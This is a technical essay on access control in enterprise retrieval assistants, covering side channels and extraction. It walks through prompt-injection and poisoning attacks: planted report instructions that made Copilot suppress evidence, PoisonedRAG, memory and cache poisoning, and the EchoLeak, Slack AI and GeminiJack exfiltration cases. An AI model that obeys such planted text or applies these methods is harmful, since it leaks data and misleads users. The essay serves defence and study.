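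Rejection is harder to copy from databases, because a database can decide whether to reject a query without using hidden data. According to Kanza and colleagues, Rizvi's system accepts a query if it can rewrite the query using only views that the user is authorised to see. In the stricter version, the rewritten query must give the same result as the original for every possible database. A looser version, which Zhang and Mendelzon studied further in *Authorization Views and Conditional Query Containment*, requires this only for every database that would look the same to this user. In both versions, the decision depends only on the rules and on data the user can already see, so she learns nothing about hidden data from a refusal.

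A question in ordinary language could match any chunk, so a retrieval system has to search restricted material to determine whether it is relevant. If the system then refuses to answer, or reports "three results withheld", the user learns something about that material. A customer could ask whether the Leeds office is closing, then ask the same about Hull, and compare the notices. The comparison is imprecise because similarity search finds near matches for almost anything, but the customer can repeat both questions in different words.

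The assistant could avoid this leak by stating in every answer to a customer that it searched only public documents and that internal records may contain more. This wording depends on the customer's trust level, so it stays the same whatever the hidden documents contain. The model should also limit negative claims to the documents it searched, for example by saying that the public documents mention no injuries. The answer about the valve would then be accurate, but the company would still have to decide whether customers should know about the injuries.

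The best choice depends on the question and on whether a document's existence is itself a secret:

- For a question that a few documents can answer, such as how to reset a valve, silent filtering with the fixed statement is enough.
- For totals, maximums and questions such as "Has this ever happened?", the system should refuse if the user can't search the whole collection. It can make that decision from the wording of the question and the user's level.
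- If everybody knows that a document exists, as with a patient's medical record, a specific notice is useful because it lets the user request access.
- If the existence of a document is secret, as with the restructuring plan, the system should give no specific notice.

To apply the last two rules, the company has to record for each document whether the system may disclose that the document exists, because the sensitivity label alone doesn't determine this.

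Some systems give such notices by accident. If post-filtering leaves the hospital administrator with one source instead of her usual two, she can infer that the system withheld something highly relevant. Pre-filtering removes this clue.

### Combining permitted documents

A user can sometimes work out a secret from documents she is allowed to read. Kanza and colleagues describe a university that publishes one list of students with their grades and another of courses with the grades given in them, but wants to hide who takes which course. If only one person received a 78, anyone with both lists can match that student to the course.

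They measure protection by how many possibilities remain. A link between a grade and a student is k-concealed if at least k students could have received that grade, given everything the user is allowed to find out. They treat a link as concealed when k is 2. This is a weak standard for medical records because a guess between two patients may be right half the time.

The hospital has a similar problem because its administrator, who can't read clinical notes, can infer a cancer diagnosis from a bill for chemotherapy drugs. An authorisation filter can't prevent this, because she needs the bill for her work. The hospital could put less detail in billing records or keep some of them from most administrators. A retrieval assistant makes the problem worse by bringing together related chunks from files that she might never have compared herself.

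### Ranking scores that depend on hidden text

Many retrieval systems combine vector search with keyword search, which is better at finding exact names and part numbers. Keyword search gives more weight to rare words because they distinguish documents better. A common measure of rarity is inverse document frequency,

idf(w) = ln(N / df(w)),

where N is the number of chunks and df(w) is the number that contain the word w.

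Suppose the example company is secretly negotiating to buy a firm called Calderbrook. An employee can find nine chunks that mention the firm. If no others among the 100,000 do, the weight of the word "Calderbrook" is ln(100,000 / 9) = 9.32. If a tenth, hidden chunk also contains it, the weight falls to ln(100,000 / 10) = 9.21. An employee who can see the scores and knows the formula can detect a document that the search never returns. Rarer words give a clearer signal. The weight of a word found in only one chunk falls from 11.51 to 10.82 when a second chunk contains it.

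*Side-Channel Attacks on Shared Search Indexes* (Wang, Grubbs and colleagues, 2017) describes a working attack that exploits this leak without the formula. The attacker writes a document containing the word of interest and a long random string, then searches for each. If nobody else has used the word, both searches give the document about the same score. If the search for the word gives it a lower score, somebody else's document must contain the word too.

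Search scores can reveal words in withheld documents even when the filter runs inside the search. Wang and colleagues tried two standard filters in the search engine Elasticsearch, including one that restricts the query to a single tenant's documents. With both filters, one tenant's scores for a word fell when another tenant added documents containing it, because the engine still counted words across the whole index. MySQL behaved the same way, while PostgreSQL showed no leak in their tests.

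Large services are harder to attack because they divide their index into shards, each with its own word counts, so an attacker has to place a document on every shard. Wang and colleagues did this on GitHub, a site where programmers store code, by creating 1,026 repositories over 104 hours, and found 191 shards. When the number of documents containing a word rose from one to two, the score fell from 9.04 to 8.84, whereas repeated searches for the same word varied by only a few ten-thousandths in their example.

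They then attacked their own test accounts to avoid spying on real users. In 50 trials, they hid 50 random words in a "victim" document and tested for those words and 50 others that weren't in it. The attack classified every word correctly. They could also estimate how many documents contained a word, typically to within about 0.5%.

An attacker can find longer secrets by guessing repeatedly. GitHub's limits allowed about 120,000 guesses a day from one account. Wang and colleagues estimate that somebody who knows a payment card's bank and last four digits has about a million numbers left to try. The card's check digit rules out nine in ten of these, and one account could test the remaining 100,000 on one shard in under a day. Wang and colleagues give the same time for the full million, but that would take more than eight days at GitHub's rate.

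The attack doesn't work well for short words, which are likely to appear in somebody's files by chance. Almost every random string of four or five characters already appeared somewhere on GitHub. False alarms fell below 0.5% at nine characters and to zero at eleven. A company's smaller index probably contains fewer accidental matches, so the attack might work there with shorter names.

Hiding the scores doesn't always prevent this leak. An attacker can put the guessed word in one document and a random string in another, then search for both together. If the two documents rank in a different order than they would in a tie, the guessed word appears in some other document. This worked on GitHub's website, which showed rankings without scores, but failed on Orchestrate.io, which weighted words by their order in the query.

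The attacker in these tests can write to the index as well as search it. *Strong and Provably Secure Database Access Control* points out that the usual definitions of security for Truman and non-Truman systems assume attackers who only read. This assumption fails in most companies, where employees can create wiki pages and then search for them.

### What separate word counts cost

The surest remedy is to compute each reader's scores using only the documents that reader can open. Separate indexes for each trust level do this automatically, but the example company would have to store 240,000 chunks instead of 100,000. Elastic, the company behind Elasticsearch, told Wang and colleagues that separate indexes could be too expensive for large services.

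The company can instead keep one index with a separate set of word counts for each level. Wang and colleagues' measurements suggest that this takes little space. For all of English Wikipedia, the compressed dictionary of 14.5 million terms took 200 MB, and one set of counts at four bytes per term would add 58 MB. Four levels could share the dictionary, for a total of about 430 MB. This wouldn't work for a hospital where every physician has different patients, because each physician would need a separate set of counts.

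Wang and colleagues prefer to take the word counts from public documents and use them for all users. They tested this on about 530,000 documents with 150 queries, using counts from the Enron emails in place of the collection's own. With one common scoring method, 43% of the first five results were relevant under either set of counts. With another, the share fell from 44% to 43%. Searches took about 1% longer. The test used ordinary English, so a company whose documents are full of part numbers should run its own test.

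### The equivalent in vector search

Vector search has no direct equivalent of the word-count leak. The inner product of a question and a chunk depends only on those two vectors, so adding a hidden document doesn't change a permitted chunk's score.

A system can reintroduce the leak when it processes scores before filtering. In the hospital example, the clinical note scored 0.98 and the insurer's letter 0.90. Some systems divide every score by the highest one to make scores from different searches comparable. If the system does this before removing the note, the administrator's best result shows a score of 0.90 / 0.98 = 0.92. The best result should score 1.00, so she can tell that a hidden document matched better. The system should filter first and rescale afterwards. If it combines vector and keyword results by rank, it should number the ranks after filtering.

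Approximate indexes can also reveal something about withheld documents. Hidden chunks affect the links in an HNSW graph and the centres of clusters, so they can change which permitted chunks a search finds. This signal is fainter than word counts and would be harder to exploit, because the effect of one hidden chunk on a particular search is difficult to predict. Wang and colleagues' success rates are for keyword search and don't apply to approximate indexes.

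### Response times

Hidden data can also affect how long a system takes to process a request. Wang and colleagues mention two older attacks that exploit this. Gelernter and Herzberg used response times to test whether a private search index contained particular terms, and Futoransky and colleagues recovered database entries by timing the insertion of new ones.

Language models add another source of timing differences. Many services save the computation for the beginning of a prompt and reuse it when a later prompt begins with the same text, so the first word of the answer arrives sooner. If users share this cache, one user can test a guess about how another's prompt began by timing a request. A shared cache of finished answers gives a stronger signal.

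Generating an answer through OpenAI's service took 3 to 7 seconds in Arceo and Narsing's 2026 tests, so a stored answer that arrives in a fraction of a second is obvious from one request. Smaller differences take many more requests to detect. Suppose a hidden document makes the system repeat its search, which adds 20 milliseconds, while response times vary with a standard deviation of one second. The attacker would need about (1 / 0.02)² = 2,500 requests just to reduce the standard error of the average to 20 milliseconds. On a fast local model with steadier response times, the attacker would need far fewer requests.

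A company should therefore separate its caches by permission before addressing small variations in search time. Delaying cached answers would also hide the timing difference, but users would lose the speed the cache is meant to provide.

### Letting people ask about documents they can't open

A company might want to give some users partial access. For example, it could let partners ask questions that the assistant answers from staff documents, without letting them open those documents. The authorisation filter then has to pass staff chunks to the model, so the text stays hidden from partners only if the model doesn't reveal it in its answers.

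*LeakDojo* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested how much text an attacker can copy from such a system. The attacker could only ask up to 200 questions and read the answers. Each question combined a topic chosen to retrieve new chunks with an instruction to repeat the retrieved text. The researchers tested six published attacks on fourteen models and four collections of scientific, medical, financial and corporate text.

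They measured the number of different chunks leaked as a share of the most that 200 questions could retrieve. If a system retrieves five chunks for each question, that maximum is 1,000 chunks. On Enron's emails, an attack called PoR extracted 88.3% of the maximum from Gemini 3 Flash, which would be 883 chunks in this example, and 83.2% from GPT-5.1. When PoR's questions to Gemini succeeded, they recovered the text almost word for word.

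Resistance to one attack is poor evidence that a model can keep documents private. PoR obtained only 6.8% from DeepSeek-V3 on the same emails, but RAG-Thief, another of the six attacks, obtained 64.4%.

Total leakage was roughly the product of how often the model repeated retrieved text and how much new material the questions brought up. In PoR's attack on GPT-5.1 with scientific texts, these rates were 88.5% and 49.0%. Their product is 43%, close to the measured leakage of 45.4%. A company can therefore reduce leakage by lowering either rate, for example by blocking answers that copy long passages or by limiting how many different chunks one user can retrieve.

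Zhang and colleagues also found that models that follow instructions better tend to leak more, and that making answers more faithful to the retrieved documents can increase leakage. Newer models may therefore leak more, unless their developers have trained them to refuse requests to copy text.

Blocking long copied passages doesn't stop users from extracting facts. *Fine-Grained Privacy Extraction from Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems by Exploiting Knowledge Asymmetry* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that asks open questions about likely keywords, such as "heart failure" for a medical collection. It sends each question to both the retrieval system and an ordinary language model without access to the documents, then compares the two answers sentence by sentence. A sentence about one patient's night-time joint pain has no counterpart in the ordinary model's general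 description of arthritis, so it probably came from a private record.

A trained classifier makes the final decision based on how similar the sentences are and whether they contradict each other. Chen and colleagues report an extraction accuracy of over 90% when the attacker knows the collection's subject and 80% when the collection covers several subjects unknown to the attacker. In the second case, the attack starts with ten broad questions and adds any private details it finds to later questions. The method examines one answer at a time, so these figures don't measure how much of the collection an attacker could copy.

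The two studies support treating users as able to read any document the assistant draws on when it answers them in free text. The strongest reason is that an ordinary answer can reveal a secret without either attack. If a partner asks what next year's prices will be and the assistant answers correctly from the draft budget, she learns the prices even if the answer copies no sentence from it.

The two permissions still differ for documents that are valuable mainly as a whole. At PoR's best rate, copying all 50,000 staff chunks would take more than 11,000 questions, and probably many more, because later questions would return more and more chunks the attacker already had. A limit of 50 questions a day would make this take at least seven months, giving the company time to notice. That might be adequate protection for a long technical manual, but it would not protect a one-page list of planned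 redundancies.

A stricter version of the level could allow only answers of a fixed kind, such as the number of complaints about a valve each month. Even counts can reveal individual records if users compare enough of them. For example, if the count rises by one on the day a colleague files a complaint, her complaint was probably about that valve.

### Accounts that work together

Differential privacy limits what anybody can learn about one record from a system's output. The system adds random noise, so that its output would have been almost as likely without that record. Formally, a randomised mechanism M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two collections D and D′ that differ in one document, and any set S of possible outputs,

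Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

A smaller ε means stronger protection, and δ is a small allowance for cases where the limit fails. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that the index contains a certain document. If ε is 1 and we ignore δ, nothing she sees can raise that probability above 73%.

*Auditing Privacy in Multi-Tenant RAG under Account Collusion* (Burnat, 2026) analyses retrieval systems that add noise to every chunk's similarity score and then select the top-k chunks. Selecting the chunks before adding noise would reveal which ones had the best true scores. These systems give each account its own privacy budget, ε_acc, but people with several accounts can pool their results.

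In the simplest case, each query gives a small signal about whether the document is present, plus fresh noise. Ten accounts together collect ten times the signal. Their noise grows only by √10, or 3.16, because random errors partly cancel, so the combined signal is 3.16 times clearer. The formal argument treats k accounts with n queries each as one person with kn queries. To keep one account within its budget, the system allows each query about ε_acc / √(2n ln(1/δ)). Combining all kn queries then gives approximately

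√(2kn ln(1/δ)) × ε_acc / √(2n ln(1/δ)) = √k × ε_acc.

With a budget of 1 each, ten accounts reach a joint ε of about 3.16 and fifty reach 7.07. The ceiling on our suspicious user's probability rises from 73% to 96% and then to 99.9%, even though no account exceeds its own budget. These figures leave out a second term in Burnat's bound, which is proportional to k. With δ at one in a million, including that term raises the upper bounds on the joint ε to about 3.9 and 10.7. The square-root rule is most accurate when the joint ε is below 1.

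The result also depends on several assumptions:

- Every query gets new, independent noise. If the system reused the same noise for a repeated question, a second account couldn't average it away by asking the same thing.
- All the accounts search the same index. Accounts belonging to other tenants learn nothing about it unless access control fails.
- The encoder stays the same during the period that the budget covers. Budgets reset when the next period begins, so one patient user can gradually collect what several accounts could collect at once.
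- The two collections differ in one document. If ten documents discuss the restructuring plan, the guarantee for the plan as a whole is much weaker.
- The analysis covers only which chunks the system retrieves. It sets no limit on what the model then writes about them.

The last assumption makes the method a poor way to protect documents that a user may ask about but not open. Once the noisy search selects the draft budget, the model can quote it in full. Without noise, cooperating accounts also gain more than the square-root estimate. Ten accounts with 200 questions each could copy up to ten times as much text as one account.

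A company should therefore set limits for whoever controls the accounts. In the example company, a customer can open another account with a new email address, but a partner firm needs a contract, so all of that firm's logins can share one allowance. For noisy retrieval, the company can choose each account's budget based on how many accounts might collude. To keep fifty accounts to a joint ε of about 1, it would give each an ε of about 0.14. Burnat's proposed audit can check such a limit, but only up to a number of colluding accounts that the company declares in advance. Burnat acknowledges that this number may be hard to estimate if the colluders vary their behaviour.

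## How low-trust writers influence what high-trust users are told

The controls described so far restrict which documents users can read. Users also need protection from the documents themselves, because anyone whose text reaches the index can influence the answers that more trusted users receive, even without access to restricted files.

### Why the authorisation filter lets hostile text through

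Suppose a customer of the example company files a support ticket claiming that a salesman promised him a full refund. The finance director later asks the assistant what the company promised him. She is allowed to read the ticket, so the filter correctly lets it into the prompt. An unchecked claim then reaches the person who can approve the refund. Secrecy rules permit this because they only restrict information from flowing to less trusted people.

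The simplest harm is that the model repeats false evidence as if it were true. If the search also finds the salesman's written offer, the answer may mention both the false evidence and the offer, and the director can see that they conflict.

Hostile text can also suppress true evidence, so that she has no conflict to notice. It can fill all the space for retrieved documents in the prompt. If the system gives the model five chunks and the customer wrote all five, the model never receives the written offer. Hostile text can also include an instruction that makes the model ignore other documents or refuse to answer.

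An instruction can also make the assistant disclose something or take an action with the director's permissions. This doesn't depend on her believing anything, and she may see only an ordinary-looking answer.

### ConfusedPilot and the two sales reports

*ConfusedPilot* (RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues, 2024) tested false evidence and suppression on Microsoft 365 Copilot, using an invented company. Alice, a regional sales manager, reports that fleece jacket sales rose by 25% to 65% in her three regions and recommends expanding into a fourth. Bob, the executive sales director, asks Copilot about sales before making decisions. Eve, a saleswoman in Alice's division, wants to damage the company's business there, so she writes a report with a similar title, claiming that sales fell by the same percentages and that the company is closing its operations in the area. All three employees have permission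 to open both reports.

Eve's first attempt failed. When Bob asked about jacket sales, Copilot described both reports, named their authors and linked to each. RoyChowdhury and colleagues expected Bob to notice the contradiction and Eve's report to come under suspicion.

Eve then added a claim to her report that it took precedence over all others. Copilot now described only her report, wherever in the text she put the claim. The answer still linked to her file, so Bob could have traced the false figures to her. Eve removed the link by adding a request not to cite the report, supposedly for privacy. When she also marked her report as confidential, Copilot refused to answer Bob's question at all, although Alice's report was still in the collection, unedited, and he was entitled to read it.

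She could also destroy the evidence and still mislead Bob, because Copilot answered from an index that lagged behind the files. After she deleted her report, Copilot kept using it for about 42 seconds, and Bob received the false figures with a broken link. If she kept the file and removed only the false text, Copilot kept using that text for about 74 seconds.

The same lag could leak secrets from a file that somebody shared by mistake, because text from genuine documents stayed available for about three minutes after its removal. Eve's deletion trick would work only if Bob asked his question within a minute or so, but she would have much longer on a system that refreshes its index hourly.

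False figures can outlast the report they came from. If Bob saves Copilot's answer in a planning document and shares it, Copilot can retrieve that document for other employees, who then see the figures under an executive's name. A system that labels documents by author would give Bob's document his higher integrity label. The document would keep Eve's low label if the system instead gave derived text the label of its least reliable source. RoyChowdhury and colleagues showed that two of their attacks work in combination, but they mostly described this kind of spread and didn't measure how many documents or answers it would affect.

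The researchers found that a planted report took between 74 seconds and about 12 minutes to change Copilot's answers, and took longer when there were more related documents. They published no success rates, so readers can't tell how often Copilot ignored the added sentences. The printed answers also contain an unexplained error. In Eve's report, sales in the northern region fell to $1.1 million, but the answers combine her 65% fall with Alice's figure of $11.1 million. Copilot may have mixed up the two reports, or the researchers may have written up the example incorrectly.

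The results describe the Copilot of 2024, and planted sentences that worked then may fail now. Newer models still follow planted instructions some of the time. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tested this by putting an instruction into text that an agent read while doing a task. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, the agent carried out the instruction during that task in 21% to 25% of runs. That rate is too low for an attacker to rely on, but high for an assistant that reads other people's text all day. Agents like these can also use tools to read email or manage a calendar, so a planted instruction can do more than distort an answer.

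### Five planted texts among millions

Eve's report was one of a few documents on its subject. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) investigated whether an attacker could get false text retrieved from a collection of millions of documents.

The attacker in Zou and colleagues' study chooses a question and a false answer, for example that Tim Cook is the chief executive of OpenAI. Each planted text must have a vector close enough to the question's to reach the top-k, and a model that reads only this text must give the false answer. These requirements can conflict, because a copy of the question would match it perfectly but support no answer. The researchers therefore built each text from two parts, one to match the question and one to supply false evidence. A language model wrote the evidence, usually within two or three attempts. The texts contained no instructions, so a filter that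 looks for commands would miss them.

The researchers planted five texts for each question in a collection of 2,681,468 passages from Wikipedia. The attacker couldn't see the collection or query the encoder or the model. With Google's PaLM 2, the system gave the attacker's false answer to 97 of 100 questions. The rate was 99% in a collection of 5.2 million passages and 91% in one of 8.8 million. GPT-4 gave the false answer to 92–97% of questions.

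The size of the collection gave little protection because the planted texts had to outrank only the few passages closest to the question. The system gave the model five passages, and on average 4.8 of them were planted. The attack therefore supplied false evidence and left almost no room for true evidence.

Both parts of the text mattered in the first collection. Texts that matched the question but contained no evidence produced the false answer 3% of the time. Texts with the evidence but without the matching part produced it 69% of the time, because the search missed about half of them.

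These figures are for short factual questions and models that are now old. Even without an attack, the system answered only 70% of the questions from the first collection correctly. The attacker also had to know each question in advance. That is a strong assumption about strangers, but a customer with a grievance who expects someone at the company to look up his refund can guess the question fairly well, and he can easily file five tickets.

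Later attacks used fewer poisoned texts. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) allows the attacker only one per question and reports better results than earlier attacks on several datasets. A single text can't fill a prompt that holds five, so it has to influence the answer more than the true passages in the same prompt.

### Poisoning a whole topic

Attackers often know what people will ask about but not how they will word it. *Poisoning the Neighborhood* (Chen, Wang and Zhang, 2026) tested how well older attacks work under this condition. PoisonedRAG's texts always reached the top results for the questions they were written for. For new questions on the same topic, at least one of its texts reached the top results 90.8% of the time in a collection of 10,000 documents, but 9.6% in a collection of 100,000. The rate for Topic-FlipRAG, an attack designed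 for topics, fell from 93.7% at 10,000 documents to 9.2% at 500,000.

Part of the fall came from genuine documents, because a large collection has more of them competing for the same few places in the results. Approximate search also made the attack harder, because an HNSW index visits only some of its vectors and can miss a planted document that would have scored well.

Chen and colleagues designed an attack for these conditions. It plants 40 or 60 documents. Most address different ways of asking about the topic, and two to four cover what the rest have in common. HNSW links similar vectors, so the planted documents tend to become neighbours in the graph, and a search that reaches one often finds more. All the documents recommend the same product or measure for the same claimed benefit, with background, a mechanism and results to support it. The model therefore receives what looks like agreement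 between several sources.

The experiments tested the attack on eight topics in health, lifestyle, personal finance and household safety, using questions from people who want advice. The table shows results for collections of two million documents with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. An attack counts as successful if the answer adopts the planted claim and promotes the attacker's choice.

| Collection and questions | Questions that retrieved planted text | Questions on which the attack succeeded |
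|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, generated questions | 72–74% | 29–31% |
| Wikipedia, real users' questions | 59–61% | 24–26% |
| Medical abstracts | 48–50% | 21–23% |
| Company filings | 49–54% | 16–18% |
| Environmental health texts | 93–94% | 41–42% |

Forty documents are 0.002% of such a collection. When Chen and colleagues adapted PoisonedRAG to the same goal on Wikipedia, it succeeded on at most 0.12% of questions. Their own attack succeeded more often in smaller collections, including on 41% to 43% of attempts among 500,000 Wikipedia documents. The example company has only 100,000 chunks, so it would probably be less protected than any collection in the table.

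The links between planted documents contributed less than the paper's emphasis on them suggests. The few central documents raised retrieval by 9 to 10 percentage points when the search explored the graph only briefly, but the advantage specific to HNSW fell below one point when the search explored widely. Most of the attack's reach came from planting documents that covered many ways of asking a question, so a company probably couldn't stop it by switching to an exact search.

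The success rates are less certain than the retrieval rates. Chen and colleagues judged answers by matching keywords and their synonyms, which can misclassify an answer that mentions the claim with reservations. The other model they tested, Qwen3-30B, is also fairly small, and larger models may respond differently to the same evidence. Qwen3-30B's success rates on Wikipedia were slightly lower, at 26% to 28%.

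This attacker only has to publish documents in public or third-party sources that the system may later copy, and needs no access to the index. The attack is therefore a serious concern for assistants that collect web pages. A company that indexes only its own files can be attacked in the same way through any channel that brings in outsiders' text, such as tickets, emails and suppliers' brochures.

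Attackers can also try to stop a system from answering. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier attack, Jamming, in which planted "blocker" documents make a system refuse particular questions. Eve likewise made the system refuse to answer Bob by marking her report as confidential.

### Planting text in an agent's memory

An attacker who can't add documents may still be able to add memories. In *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) attacked agents that keep one memory for all their users. Each agent saves past questions with the reasoning it used to answer them, then retrieves the most similar ones as worked examples for new questions.

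In the medical version, the attacker wants anyone who asks about one patient to receive another patient's data. He has an ordinary account and can't edit the memory. He asks questions that contain a false explanation of where the first patient's data is stored, and the agent saves its own mistaken reasoning. When a clinician later asks about that patient, the agent retrieves the saved reasoning and imitates it. A filter wouldn't detect the swap if the clinician may read both patients' records.

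Across three agents, 98.2% of attempts planted the intended reasoning. On average, the agents repeated that reasoning in response to 76.8% of later questions about the targeted patient, drug, product or term. This repeat rate was 57% for swapped patients and 99% for a shopping agent running on GPT-4o.

Correct memories can crowd out false ones. When Dong and colleagues increased the number of other users' harmless questions from 25 to 100, the attack's success rate at swapping patients fell from 69% to 31%. Its success rate against the shopping agent stayed at about 98%.

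Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, repeated the patient attack and found a larger effect. When they started with six correct memories, two of them about the targeted patient, the attack's success rate fell from 62% to about 7% with GPT-4o-mini and from 53% to zero with Llama 3.1 8B. They tested only one pair of patients, and their agent chose memories by counting the letters that differed between two questions, whereas Dong and colleagues mostly compared vectors. The exact figures may therefore not carry over to other agents. Both studies suggest that false memories do the most damage when there are few correct ones, as with a newly admitted patient.

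Separate memories for each user would block this attack unless the attacker took over the victim's account. They wouldn't help if the hostile text arrived in something the victim's own agent reads. Yang and colleagues studied that case, with an attacker who controls one result from one tool, such as an email that misstates where the user wants invoices sent. If the agent believes the email, it may misdirect one invoice, and if it has memory, it can also save the false preference and misdirect every later invoice.

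In one test, agents worked through long series of tasks with five different memory systems. A simple planted instruction affected at least one later task in 15% to 46% of the series, depending on the system. Instructions tailored to each memory system did so in 30% to 71%. In a separate test, the planted text had to compete with about 48 harmless conversations the agents had already stored. It still affected later tasks in 13% to 45% of the series with four of the systems, but in none with the fifth, Letta.

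The systems differed mainly in what they retrieved. Graphiti nearly always stored the simple instruction in some form but retrieved it in only a third of later tasks, because its search returns short facts about relationships instead of the original text. A-MEM, which searches notes from whole sessions, retrieved it in 90% of them.

Agents also copied the planted text into new memories. In about 40% of the cases where A-MEM retrieved the simple instruction in a later task, at least some of it came from these copies. Deleting the original memory might therefore not remove the instruction. Several memories that repeat the same instruction can also make it look like an established rule, much as Bob's planning document would lend support to Eve's figures.

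*When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) describes an earlier attack that required an agent to store the same text hundreds of times, and calls it unrealistic because simple removal of duplicates would stop it. Yang and colleagues planted the text only once, and their results show that repetition isn't necessary. The results cover one agent's memory over time and don't measure spread between users.

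Restricting what an agent remembers would reduce the danger but make the agent less useful. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that saving and retrieving memories freely helps agents with long tasks but gives attackers more opportunities.

### Shared answers and ratings

An attacker can plant an answer in a shared cache without adding a document or a memory. In *From Similarity to Vulnerability*, such an attack replaced another user's answer in 86% of attempts and redirected an agent's use of tools in 90.6%. The attacker couldn't inspect the cache's encoder, so they prepared matching questions with a publicly available one. In a case study, the attack made a financial agent place an order that its user hadn't intended.

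*Similarity Is Not Validity* (2026) attributes the weakness to the vectors, which can lose the information needed to tell whether a stored answer fits a new question. Checking the wording of the stored question blocked 82.0% to 98.2% of poisoned entries at a false-positive rate of 5%.

Users can also exert influence through ratings. Dong and colleagues' shopping agent saves only tasks that its user rates as successful, which offers no protection when the user is the attacker. Their attack planted 99% of the entries it attempted in the GPT-4o version of the agent.

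Ratings could also change the order of search results. Suppose the example company's search adds 0.01 to a document's score for each "helpful" vote. For a question about valve settings, the current manual scores 0.90 and a withdrawn one scores 0.84. Seven customer accounts could raise the withdrawn manual to 0.91 and put it first for everyone, including engineers, without having written any of it. If the company counts votes separately for each trust level, customers' votes can't change what engineers see.

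The attacks require quite different kinds of access, which matters more to a company than their success rates:

| Study | What the attacker must be able to do | What the attacker must anticipate |
|---|---|---|
| RoyChowdhury and colleagues | Share a document with a colleague | The topic |
| Zou and colleagues | Add five texts per question | The question |
| *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* | Add one text per question | The question |
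| Chen and colleagues | Publish 40 to 60 documents where the system may collect them | The topic |
| Dong and colleagues | Ask questions of an agent with shared memory | A name or term in the question |
| Yang and colleagues | Control one thing the agent reads | The kind of task |
| *From Similarity to Vulnerability* | Ask questions of a system with a shared cache | The question |

A customer of the example company could meet several of these requirements by filing tickets, and others just by using the assistant if customers and staff shared an agent's memory or a cache.

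### Disclosures in products

In August 2024, the security firm PromptArmor disclosed a similar attack on Slack AI, the assistant in the workplace messaging service Slack. The assistant searched a user's private channels and all public channels, including those she hadn't joined. PromptArmor showed that someone could post an instruction in a public channel and wait for a colleague to ask about a password-like key she kept in a private one. The assistant then offered her a link containing the key, and clicking it would have sent the key to the attacker. The answer cited her own message but not the attacker's. Slack released a patch and said it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data.

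EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that the research group Aim Labs disclosed in June 2025, let an attacker without an account in an organisation steal its data. The attacker would send an employee an email containing hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot a related question, Copilot would retrieve the email along with internal data. Its answer could include an image address containing some of that data, and the employee's browser would send the data out by requesting the image automatically, without a click. The email also got past Microsoft's detector for planted instructions. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said it had affected no customers.

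In December 2025, Noma Security described GeminiJack, a flaw in Google's Gemini Enterprise, which searches a company's documents, emails and calendars. An attacker could put instructions in a shared document, a calendar invitation or an email. If an employee's ordinary search retrieved those instructions, the assistant would follow them, gathering other company data and sending it out through an image request. Google changed how the product handles retrieval.

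In all three cases, the assistant read the attacker's text and private data in the same prompt, and its answer could trigger a request to an outside server. The authorisation filter allowed both the text and the data because the user was entitled to see them. The cases differed mainly in the access the attacker needed. Attacking Slack AI required an account in the same workspace, whereas the other two attacks required only sending an email.

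The Copilot fault of early 2026 was of another kind, because it involved no text from an outsider.

These disclosures were demonstrations by researchers, not thefts they had caught. There is some evidence of deliberate manipulation outside the laboratory. Yang and colleagues cite a February 2026 Microsoft security report on manipulating assistants' memories for profit, which Microsoft calls "AI recommendation poisoning".

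False answers are harder to detect than leaks. A stolen key may leave a trace in a log of outgoing requests, but a director who closes a sales region because of a planted report may think she simply made a poor decision. The small number of known cases is therefore weak evidence that such manipulation is rare.

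## Limiting the weight of unvetted documents in an answer

The authorisation filter lets both honest and false customer tickets into the finance director's prompt, but the system can use integrity labels to limit their influence. From strictest to most lenient, it can leave tickets out, cap how many appear in the top-k, lower their rank, or show them with a warning. Stricter options limit an attacker's influence more but also exclude more of the honest tickets, because honest and false tickets carry the same label.

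### Leaving unvetted documents out

If the system excludes text written by customers, a customer who wants a refund that nobody promised him cannot affect the answer it gives the director, no matter how many tickets he files.

An attacker can still try to get his text into a document with a higher-trust label. *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) cites Yedidel Louck's argument that attackers can do this, for example, by getting an agent to summarise their text or a trusted tool to repeat it. Excluding unvetted documents therefore works only if a summary keeps the label of its least reliable source.

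If the company excludes unvetted documents, it loses information that only outsiders have. Customers may report a faulty batch of valves days before an engineer writes anything about it. During those days, an employee who asks about known faults gets an answer from old manuals. Exclusion works well for questions that an official document should settle, such as where to send a repayment, but poorly for questions about faults.

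### Capping the places they can take

Suppose the model receives five chunks and the company allows at most two of them to come from customers' tickets. The system should search the vetted chunks and the tickets separately, and take up to two results from the ticket search. If it instead took the top five results overall and then dropped the surplus tickets, five false tickets could fill the list, and the model would receive only two false tickets.

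*MuninAI* (Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti, 2026) describes Munin, a research assistant that searches a research group's own papers, open-access literature and the web. Among the outside results, it reserves three places for web pages and four for open-access papers. Without these limits, web pages would dominate because they are numerous and share superficial wording with the question. An outside result also needs a similarity of at least 0.62, so a weak match can't fill an empty place. The researchers set that threshold using 30 retrieved candidates and one encoder, and they warn that it won't carry over to another encoder.

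Munin's places are a ranking choice, not a security measure, but the cap also limits an attacker, because the customer gets at most two places however closely his tickets match the question and however many he files. In *TriShieldRAG*, Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested a system with three layers of defence. Attacks succeeded on 13% of questions when one of the five retrieved documents was false and on 42% when two were. A company that wants real protection from a cap may therefore have to set it at one.

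A cap on unvetted documents doesn't stop a single ticket from giving the assistant a harmful instruction, and only restrictions on the assistant's later actions can limit the damage. If no vetted document covers the question, the tickets also supply all the evidence, even though only two are included.

A cap of two tickets harms honest users less than excluding all tickets, since a report of a faulty valve can still reach the prompt. However, false tickets can fill both places and keep honest ones out. An employee who wants to know what customers say about a valve also needs many more than two tickets, so the system should lift the cap when she chooses to search tickets.

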